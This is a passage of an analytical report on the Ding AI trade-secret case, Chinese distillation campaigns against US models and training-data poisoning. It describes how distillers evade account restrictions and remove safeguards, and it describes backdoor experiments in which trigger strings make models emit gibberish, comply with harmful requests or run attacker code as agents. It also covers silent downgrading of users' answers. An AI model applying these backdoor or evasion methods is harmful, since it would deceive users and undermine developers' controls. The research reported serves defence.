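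Prosecutors had stronger evidence in the older case of Dongfan Chung, an engineer who worked on the space shuttle. In 1979 he wrote to a Chinese professor that he hoped to contribute to China's modernisation. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Chung* (2011) describes this letter and others from the 1980s, all written long before the conduct the government prosecuted him for. Most thieves are unlikely to leave such a record. If they copy first and look for customers later, as Ding seems to have done, prosecutors will often have to settle for the lesser charge.

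The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is also appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### What a prosecution can achieve

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge as calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

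The sentence is short partly because federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on financial loss. Google still had its documents, and the defence argued that the company had suffered no actual loss, so the standard range was zero to six months (MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026)). Chhabria went above that range. Basing sentences on financial loss works well for stolen cash but poorly for copied secrets, because the owner can keep its documents and still lose its lead over a rival.

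It is hard to know how many people such a sentence deters. An engineer might risk a year in prison for a stake in a company worth many millions. But Ding also lost his career, and his lawyers said he might have to leave the United States. Another Bay Area engineer, Gong, was sentenced to nearly four years for trade-secret theft, according to the Department of Justice, though his files included designs for sensors that detect missile launches. Prosecution has much less effect on a foreign intelligence officer who never enters the country.

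Prosecution can also be slow. Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial* reports that the Justice Department abandoned a case against Chinese steel companies after 15 years, a few days into the trial.

The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says Google's material is "still gone" whichever law applies, but the evidence is less clear. The FBI seized Ding's devices and the contents of his accounts, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the trade secrets to anyone. Nobody can prove that no other copy exists, though, and a prosecution can't erase what an engineer remembers. When Rongshu's chairman asked whether Google's internal library was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. He was only partly right, because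 engineers may take their general skills to a new employer, but a secret design stays protected even if they have memorised it. It would be very difficult to prove which of the two someone had used in a laboratory in Shanghai.

The government can put pressure on foreign companies without a trial. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three of MiraclePlus's affiliates under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) identifies as the legal basis. The measures may include freezing assets in the United States and restricting access to banks, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). Ding's lawyers say Zhisuan is defunct, so the sanctions matter mainly to MiraclePlus, which has backed several prominent Chinese start-ups. MiraclePlus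 denies investing in Zhisuan. The indictment states that Ding signed away 7 per cent of Zhisuan in return for capital, but not whether MiraclePlus paid.

### What the FBI can offer before a theft

Google contacted the FBI only after the tip of 29 December. Agents moved quickly and searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his flight, but he had been taking files since May 2022. The FBI can also help companies before a theft, and in June 2026 the president instructed it to work with AI companies.

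The simplest help a counterintelligence agency can offer is a briefing on how foreign recruiters approach engineers, how talent programmes work and what kinds of information foreign services want. Such a briefing might have prompted Google to ask whether staff with access to chip designs were raising money abroad. Briefings cost little and reveal no secrets, but they don't identify a thief.

The FBI can also warn a company about a particular threat, such as a foreign service's interest in one of its laboratories. Such warnings, like the NSA's, may be vague to protect secret sources. A company that suspects an employee will naturally want to cut off access at once, but investigators may want to watch the suspect long enough to learn who else is involved. In Ding's case, watching for a few more months might have produced better evidence of intent, at the risk of losing more documents.

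The FBI can give companies only limited help with vetting. It can explain which warning signs to look for and help a company understand a suspicious foreign partner, but it generally can't share its files on an applicant for an ordinary private job. The company has to check references and outside interests itself, and references can be false. Prosecutors said Ding gave MiraclePlus an email address he had set up in the name of a Google vice-president. When MiraclePlus wrote to ask for a call about him, someone using the account agreed, though it is unclear whether the call took place.

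### The Justice Department's task force

On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate its work on AI. Attorney General Todd Blanche had created it in a 13 October memorandum. He or two of his officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, will chair it, and the FBI and the department's National Security Division each have a seat, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new task force takes over the staff and open matters of an AI task force the department announced in January.

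The memorandum gives it six functions, set out in the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It will:

- organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI
- keep investigations by different offices from getting in each other's way
- recommend priorities
- deal with the president's Super Intelligence Force and other agencies
- absorb the January task force and coordinate the civil lawsuits the department brings over AI
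- write guidance for prosecutors and advise on new laws

When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI case and again before they bring charges or settle. They can skip the notice in an emergency, such as when evidence could be lost. This exception matters in insider cases, where a suspect may be about to leave the country.

The task force covers much more than theft, including fraud and other crimes committed with AI. The memorandum creates no new offence, and prosecutors must still prove the same things about a foreign government. The guidance could be the most useful result for cases like Ding's. It could include advice to match each act of copying with evidence of intent from the same period, and to explain that link to the jury.

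### Suspicion of Chinese-born researchers

Critics of these prosecutions say that suspicion falls on people because they come from China. They point to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme from President Trump's first term that included a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. The Biden administration ended it in 2022. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought Ding's case if another country had been involved (Law360's *USA v. Ding*). He later rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*).

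The critics add that suspicion harms security too. Many of the researchers American AI companies depend on were born in China, and those who expect colleagues to treat them as spies may go home or never come. In a message in Ding's case, one of his employees compared their situation with that of Qian Xuesen, the best-known example of such a loss. Qian was a rocket scientist trained in the United States. American officials accused him of communist sympathies during the red scare of the 1950s, and he left for China, where he helped develop its first satellite and its intercontinental missiles, probably a greater gain for China than any theft of documents.

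Prosecutors reply that they charged Ding for what he did. Casey Boome, one of the trial lawyers, told the jury that it was no crime to start a business in China or to want the country to succeed. The theft convictions support their position. Ding uploaded secret documents for a year, hid two jobs and arranged false badge scans, and an employee of any origin who did the same would deserve investigation.

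But that answers only part of the complaint, because the judge's remark was about which cases prosecutors choose to bring. A fair trial for Ding doesn't show that they would pursue an engineer who took the same files to a start-up in Paris. Officials can argue that a greater effort by China to acquire AI technology justifies greater attention to thefts that might benefit it. That argument supports scrutiny of ties to particular Chinese companies or state programmes much more strongly than scrutiny of everyone born in China.

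A company can identify suspects more accurately by monitoring behaviour than by looking at where staff were born. Suppose it employs 2,000 Chinese-born engineers and one of them is stealing. Treating them all as suspects would put 1,999 innocent people under suspicion and miss any thief born elsewhere. A search for staff who had moved hundreds of internal documents to personal accounts would produce a much shorter list, and Ding would have been on it in the summer of 2022.

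## Chinese distillation campaigns and the advisory of September 2026

A company can copy a rival's AI abilities without an insider like Ding. It can open accounts with the rival, ask the rival's model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of doing this in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory they released on 8 September 2026.

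### How answers become a copy

In distillation, a "student" model learns from answers supplied by a "teacher" model. Suppose a company wants its student to write better software. Its staff prepare several hundred thousand programming tasks, send them to the teacher and save each answer with its task. They then discard the bad answers, which is fairly easy in programming because a computer can run the code to check whether it works. The remaining pairs resemble exercises that human experts might have written, but cost a small fraction as much.

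The student trains on these pairs as any language model trains on text, except that it predicts the next token of the teacher's answer. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the student gave that token, so it is about 2.3 for a probability of 10 per cent and about 0.2 for 80 per cent. After enough examples, the student tends to answer similar new questions the way the teacher would.

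A developer needs fewer examples to distil its own model than a customer would, because the developer can see the probability the model gave to every possible next token. A customer usually sees only the token the model chose.

The most valuable answers include the teacher's reasoning. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. If the answer to a maths problem is 204, a student trained only on "204" has almost nothing to imitate. A 600-word chain of thought shows it which method the teacher tried first, where that method failed and how the teacher checked the result.

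DeepSeek measured the benefit of distillation in its 2025 paper on R1, its reasoning model. Its researchers trained a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, most of them reasoning problems. The resulting model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. When the researchers instead trained the same Qwen model by trial and error, it solved 47 per cent. This use of distillation was uncontroversial because DeepSeek owned R1.

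Many American developers hide the full chain of thought or show customers only a summary. Distillers have tried to get around this by having a model write an account of how it reached an earlier answer, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. That account may differ from the hidden steps, but a student model can still learn a good deal from a plausible worked solution.

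The student model learns the teacher's abilities without receiving its weights. The student has its own weights, perhaps far fewer, but many different sets of weights can produce similar answers. The distiller still gets less than someone who steals the weights, because a student learns mainly what the questions cover. One trained on programming tasks won't gain much of the teacher's knowledge of medicine. The distiller also needs a decent model to start from, along with chips and engineers.

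A distilled model may not inherit its teacher's safeguards, because the distiller chooses the questions and can delete any refusals. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, raised this problem in an April 2026 memorandum to federal agencies. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he wrote that distillation lets foreign companies deliberately remove security protections from the resulting models.

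### What the developers disclosed

As early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to the legal journal Just Security. OpenAI accused Chinese competitors of distillation on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic did the same on 23 February, according to Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*.

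*Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of massive 'distillation' attack on Claude* (ARY News, 2026) gives Anthropic's February totals, and *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports a second set from a June letter. An exchange is one request and the model's reply.

| Company accused | When | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
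| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together | Disclosed February 2026 | More than 24,000 | More than 16 million |
| MiniMax's share | | | 13 million |
| Moonshot AI's share | | | More than 3.4 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Almost 25,000 | More than 28.8 million |

MiniMax and Moonshot account for nearly all of the February total, so DeepSeek accounts for at most a few hundred thousand exchanges. DeepSeek is the best known of the three, and the agencies put it first in their advisory, but it seems to have used Claude the least. It may have relied more on other companies' models, or hidden its use of Claude better.

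Alibaba's campaign, which Anthropic called the largest known attack of its kind on the company, lasted 45 days and averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. That rate was enough to match the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment in about 30 hours. But each account sent only about 26 requests a day, and a busy programmer can easily send more, so Anthropic could hardly have found the campaign by looking for unusually heavy users.

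The campaign was probably cheap as well. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long and Alibaba paid $25 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $720,000. That is less than 1 per cent of the cost of training GPT-4, which was $78 million according to RAND's report.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how the company identified the culprits in February by matching internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared equipment. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The prompts also differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus.

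Such evidence can tie an account to a company's network, but it doesn't show what the company did with the answers. According to the agencies, MiniMax's engineers also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for their everyday work. Some of the exchanges Anthropic counted may therefore have been ordinary programming by people who weren't supposed to have access. A programming assistant can also take dozens of exchanges to finish one task, so 13 million exchanges don't equal 13 million useful training examples.

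Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion. In the same post, it argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting AI chip exports, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. But Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it gains little by announcing that outsiders can copy its main product.

### The six companies

The agencies say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The table summarises the accusations against each company.

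| Company | When | American models used | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing, tasks for agents |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT | Software engineering, customer service, images and characters |
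| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Coding, tasks for agents |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT | Reasoning |

According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax's engineers tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product. The agencies date Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, several months before the campaign Anthropic described in June. The agencies' accusation is consistent with Anthropic's, but neither confirms the other.

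The agencies give two reasons for treating this as a security matter as well as a commercial one. Distillation lets Chinese developers keep catching up with US developers while spending less on computing power, electricity and basic research. Better Chinese models could also strengthen military and cyberattack abilities that China might use against the United States and its allies, according to Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction*. The president's June 2026 memorandum on protecting frontier models also mentions malicious distillation.

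### Resellers, proxies and warning signs

American developers restrict access from China, so a Chinese company that wants to use their models has to hide its location. The agencies say some requests go directly to the developer's API from fraudulent accounts. Others pass through cloud companies that offer the same models, or through aggregators, which sell access to many developers' models through one connection. Some aggregators automatically remove information about the original customer, so the developer sees only the aggregator.

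Chinese customers can also use "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that buy access abroad and resell it. The distillers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams, which cost less than paying for each request. When a developer blocked one route, the distillers' software automatically moved the traffic to another.

Many people who use these routes have no plans to train a model. A programmer in Chengdu may use a transfer station because she likes Claude, and a legitimate company may use an aggregator to compare prices. ASIS International reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee found that Chinese users and firms kept their access through proxies and resellers even after American developers tightened their controls. A developer that blocked every reseller would lose legitimate customers as well as distillers.

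The agencies therefore advise developers to look for unusual patterns. Help Net Security's summary includes accounts that run day and night without the pauses of a human user, new subscriptions that reach maximum usage almost at once, personal subscriptions with the traffic of a large business, and sudden changes in a customer's identifying information. The agencies also recommend stronger checks on who is opening an account.

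Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A company that uses a model to sort customer complaints might run it all night, and someone who has just paid for a subscription may be eager to use it. Coordination between accounts is probably better evidence. If 500 accounts with different names and payment cards all stop at the same minute and start again with similar questions, one operator is probably behind them. Looking for coordination would also have helped detect a campaign like Alibaba's, where the average account looked unremarkable.

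### What outsiders can check

The evidence for the accusations presumably includes developers' account records and secret intelligence, and the public can see neither. But outsiders can compare the agencies' lists of models with the models' release dates, and some entries are inconsistent with those dates.

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But three of the 12 came out after that period, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so either the campaign lasted longer than the agencies say or the list is wrong. Most of the 12 also came out after the first versions of V3 and R1, the DeepSeek models they supposedly helped to train, so they could only have contributed to later versions.

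Moonshot's list contains 18 models, but two of the names, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, refer to the same Google product. Another entry, GPT-oss-20b, is a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot would not have needed covert access to it. These errors suggest that somebody assembled the lists in a hurry, which is a reason to be careful with the finer details but not evidence that the campaigns never happened.

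One of the agencies' more surprising claims is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The schedule would have been tight, but it was feasible. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. That is far too little time to train a leading model from scratch, but a company could collect Fable 5's answers and use them in the last stage of training.

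The agencies also call DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 states that the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. If the "true cost" of the data means what DeepSeek paid for answers, it may not have added much, since even Alibaba's much larger campaign would have cost less than $1 million on the assumptions above. If it means what American developers spent to create the abilities that were distilled, the sum would be enormous, but the dispute would then be about who deserves credit for those abilities.

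Asking a Chinese model who made it is a weak test of such claims, though some people treat an answer of "Anthropic" as proof. The web is full of text that people generated with Claude and ChatGPT, so a model can pick up their phrases and even their names from ordinary web pages.

The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. DeepSeek had touched on the subject in September 2025, in material published with its *Nature* article on R1. Its researchers wrote that they had trained V3 on ordinary web pages, some of which contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that they had not included those answers on purpose. That could explain an accidental resemblance, but it doesn't address the later accusation of an organised campaign.

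### Spoiling the answers

A developer that catches a distiller can close the account, but the distiller will notice and switch to another route. The agencies therefore recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. If the distillers don't notice, they go on paying for poor training data. According to Help Net Security, a developer can shorten the reasoning, vary the steps leading to the correct answer, make the style inconsistent or quietly send the requests to a weaker model.

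Some of these changes would do honest customers little harm. Someone asking why a program crashes can accept an inconsistent style if the explanation is right. Switching them to a weaker model would be worse, because they may get a wrong answer from a product that normally gives a good one.

Even a good detector is likely to make mistakes. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, and 25,000 of them belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of honest accounts would flag 22,500 distillers and almost 50,000 honest customers. About two in every three people receiving worse answers would be innocent. The Next Web points out that these customers would have no way of knowing their answers were worse.

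The agencies partly recognise the problem. They advise developers to tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour. Otherwise an evaluator might test a weakened version and conclude that the real model is less dangerous than it is. But a distiller could pretend to be a researcher, so the developer would have to check researchers' identities. Businesses that build products on the model wouldn't be told.

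The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which here means adding controlled random noise to the model's outputs. It is usually used to stop anyone from learning whether a particular person's record was in a dataset, and is probably less suited to hiding a general ability. A student model that trains on a million answers can average out much of the noise, while a customer who asks one question gets its full effect. The agencies suggest combining differential privacy with limits on requests and other measures.

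Anthropic had already learned how customers react to silent limits. It released Fable 5 with classifiers, programs that flag certain kinds of request. According to The Next Web (2026), these covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and the development of frontier models, and quietly sent flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic disclosed in the model's safety documentation that the limits on "frontier LLM development" would "not be visible to the user".

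The documentation ran to 319 pages, and researchers who found the passage complained loudly. A researcher who used Fable 5 to compare two training methods might have trusted a result that came partly from another model. Some researchers also objected to the limits themselves. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow the race towards self-improving AI, it should stop using its best model for such work and let everyone else have it.

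Anthropic changed the policy the next day, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson said. Users would now see when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the limits themselves. It said its terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing AI systems, and that it didn't want to help foreign adversaries improve their chips.

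The apology covered the limits on developing frontier models, which affected many people who weren't copying anything. Anthropic did not say in its statement whether it would also tell suspected distillers about their downgrades. A visible warning shows distillers which requests were detected and lets them adjust the next ones. But it also lets honest customers report a mistaken downgrade, which the developer can then correct.

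The agencies recommended silently altering answers only three months after that episode. Their advice is easier to defend for accounts that a developer has firmly linked to a distiller. If an account merely looks suspicious, the developer could instead slow its requests or ask for proof of identity. This would let some distillers collect good answers for a few more days, but it would spare many paying customers from altered answers.

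### Theft, breach of contract or competition

Calling distillation "theft" implies a crime, but distillation only partly fits the American law used against Ding, which protects information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Answers that a developer sells to millions of customers are hard to call secret, though there is a stronger case for a hidden chain of thought. The law also allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it was made. But it forbids obtaining a secret by misrepresentation, so the fake accounts may hurt the distillers more in court than the questions they asked.

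Copyright offers developers little help, because American law generally protects only works with a human author. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, although Anthropic has asked the government for help against Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Just Security argues that the government should use several existing legal powers and increase the pressure in stages.

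Breach of contract is the easiest claim to support. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to create competing systems, and the company says such a rule is standard in the industry. A developer can close the accounts of anyone who breaks it. To seek damages, it would have to sue a company in China over accounts opened under false names, and might never collect any.

The Chinese government first responded in July, when American officials threatened investigations and sanctions over Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models. It also argued that companies in both countries commonly use distillation, an argument that would be a useful defence if the denial turned out to be untrue. The ministry repeated both points the day after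 the advisory, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026).

In its September reply, the ministry accused the United States of double standards because American companies have disclosed that they distil Chinese models. Those companies often have permission. DeepSeek, for instance, released R1 under a licence that expressly allows others to train models on its answers. Distilling a model under that licence differs from opening thousands of false accounts to get around a ban.

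The ministry made a more serious complaint about the ban itself, saying that American companies abuse their market position through broad geographic restrictions in their user agreements, and that the agencies' advisory gives those terms official support. The restrictions do shut out many Chinese customers who have no interest in distillation. But removing them wouldn't make these campaigns legitimate, because even a Chinese company with an ordinary account would have to accept the rule against training competing models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies, but also offered to discuss the subject in the AI talks that the two presidents had agreed to hold.

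A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai similarly describes the April memorandum as the start of a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation". This is partly fair, since American officials have talked openly about punishing the companies involved, but it doesn't show whether the accusations are true.

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing American developers for allegedly training models on copyrighted material without permission. A developer that defends its own copying as learning from others' work will struggle to explain why a Chinese company may not learn from Claude. It can point out that it never agreed to a contract with most of the authors and didn't use false names. Those differences matter legally, though many authors would find them morally unconvincing.

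How distillation is classified affects what a government can reasonably do about it. If it is a breach of contract, developers should mostly enforce their own terms. If it is fraud organised across thousands of accounts, investigators have a reason to get involved, whatever they think about who owns an AI model's answers. The allegations by the agencies and Anthropic seem closer to fraud.

### How much of China's progress it explains

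The agencies claim, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, that distillation is the core of the six companies' AI development and not a supplement to it. But scale alone is a poor guide to how much distillation matters. A leading model is trained on trillions of tokens, and the agencies cite billions, so the distilled data would be a very small part of the total. It may still be important, because developers often teach reasoning and programming late in training with relatively few good examples. DeepSeek's experiment with 800,000 examples shows how much this late training can add.

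The same experiment shows the limits of the agencies' claim. The student was already a capable model before R1's examples improved it. To build such a model, a company has to design an architecture and keep thousands of chips working together, and it then has to serve the model to users. Claude's answers help only a little with most of this work.

American officials don't entirely agree about how good the copies are. In his April memorandum, Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release products that "appear to perform comparably" on selected benchmarks for much less money, which suggests the copies are weaker than they look. The agencies warn that distillation is steadily closing the gap. Both could be right if the copies do well on programming and mathematics, which distillers asked about most, and worse on tasks they neglected.

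Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, takes a more moderate position than the agencies. He told reporters that theft by distillation was "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, attributed the progress to technological self-reliance, as The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports. Alperovitch's explanation fits the public evidence best, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much distillation contributed.

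The effect of copying will become harder to estimate if copied abilities help to build the next model. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that MiniMax describes M2.7 as its first model to assist in its own training. If M2.7 learned some of its programming from Claude, Claude would have contributed indirectly to M2.7's successors, even if MiniMax never sent Claude another request. A fair estimate would also have to consider what Chinese developers could have achieved by training on the outputs of a model they were permitted to copy, such as one of the open models they already share with each other.

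Better defences would give outsiders some evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. If American developers shut out most distillers for a year and the leading Chinese models fell further behind, the agencies' claim would look much stronger. If the gap stayed the same, distillation was probably convenient but not essential. Other changes over the year, such as new chip restrictions, would make the result hard to interpret.

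### Why it is hard to share warnings

A distiller that spreads its requests across several developers may look ordinary to each of them. Suppose Anthropic blocks a group of accounts, and a minute later OpenAI sees a burst of similar questions from accounts that had been quiet all week. Neither company could learn much from its own records, but by comparing records they could see the traffic move and connect the two sets of accounts.

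The agencies want model developers, cloud companies and aggregators to make such comparisons regularly. According to Help Net Security, they suggest sharing internet addresses, domain names, the outside services that distillers use, and the number and timing of requests. Companies already do some of this, since other platforms helped Anthropic confirm some of its February findings. The White House also promised government help. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios, in the April memorandum, accused mostly Chinese actors of using proxy accounts and tricks to get past safeguards. Kratsios also called for the government and companies to exchange information more closely.

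The most useful information is often the hardest to share. Prompts would show most clearly that two campaigns are connected, but they can contain a customer's private letters, business plans or medical details. Companies can share internet addresses more safely, but thousands of people may use the same address through a proxy or a university network. Distillers can also change addresses within hours, so a list that lawyers take a week to clear may be useless by the time it arrives.

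Developers also compete with one another, and a detailed warning reveals to a company's rivals how it detects abuse and perhaps how many customers it has. If several leading developers agreed to refuse the same customers, a rejected company could accuse them of conspiring against it. Congress wrote the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 partly to protect companies from antitrust claims when they exchange information about cyber threats, but lawyers could dispute whether distillation counts as such a threat.

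Aggregators and cloud companies hold the records that developers most need, because they know who paid for a request before it reached the developer. But they earn money from every request, and an aggregator that questions its customers too closely may lose them to a less strict competitor, while the developer bears most of the damage from distillation. A developer can change these incentives through its contracts by selling access only to resellers that check their customers and agree to help trace suspicious traffic. The transfer stations would remain outside any such agreement, because their customers pay them to hide the information developers want.

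## Poisoned training data and the guidance of May 2025

A developer that spoils the answers it sends to suspected distillers is poisoning their training data. The developer is vulnerable to the same attack because it trains its own models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker only has to put harmful text where the developer is likely to collect it.

Some poisoned data teaches a model false claims or makes it generally worse. Other poisoned data installs a backdoor, which stays hidden until someone uses its trigger.

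### How a few documents can teach a hidden response

A model's weights generally change more during training when its predictions are worse. Suppose an attacker publishes a page that starts with a normal paragraph about plant cells, continues with an unusual string of characters, and ends with several hundred random tokens from many languages. After an English paragraph, a model might give a stray Korean syllable a probability of one in ten million. The error for that syllable is about 16, compared with about 0.2 for a token to which the model gave an 80 per cent chance. Training on the page therefore strongly shifts the model towards predicting gibberish.

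Training on clean documents counteracts the poisoning, because their paragraphs continue in ordinary words, but these documents almost never contain the attacker's string. The model can reduce its errors on both clean and poisoned documents by predicting gibberish only after the string, and further training on clean documents does little to change that behavior. This is probably why adding more of them helps less than one might expect.

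### The October 2025 experiment

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute.

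The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 clean passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of what it wrote next. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as if each token were drawn at random from 50 equally likely ones. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably worse writing.

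The table shows the results for 250 poisoned documents. The last column gives approximate readings from charts that Anthropic published.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Poisoned share | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
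| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They taught a version of Meta's Llama to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, while it still refused those without one. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

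The researchers used a harmless behaviour in the main experiment, partly because they could measure it without further training. A model with one trillion parameters would be about 77 times larger than their largest model. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages, and they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. An ordinary quality filter should also remove a page full of random tokens.

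Anthropic adds that making sure a developer collects a particular page is harder for an attacker than producing enough documents. An attacker who could guarantee that a page would be collected "could always simply make the webpage bigger". The result is therefore less alarming for developers that choose their sources carefully, but many collect text from far more websites than anyone could check.

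### Agents and opinions

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour through the whole training process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They poisoned only the first stage's data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again.

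They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that the victim's own computer might produce, such as a file path containing a particular company's name. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts when 0.1 per cent of the training text was poisoned.

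| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The rate for a single attempt would be lower, but a popular agent would encounter the trigger many times. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts. Their scores on general ability tests were within a point of clean models' scores, so a buyer relying on these tests would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

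In this experiment, 0.1 per cent means 100 million tokens, about 240 times the amount in the 250 poisoned documents of the 2025 study. The attack still sometimes worked at 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 tokens, close to the 2025 amount. Success also rose with model size in every setting the researchers tried. But their largest model had only 4 billion parameters, fewer than the largest in the 2025 study, so the trend is more a reason to test bigger models than a forecast of their behaviour.

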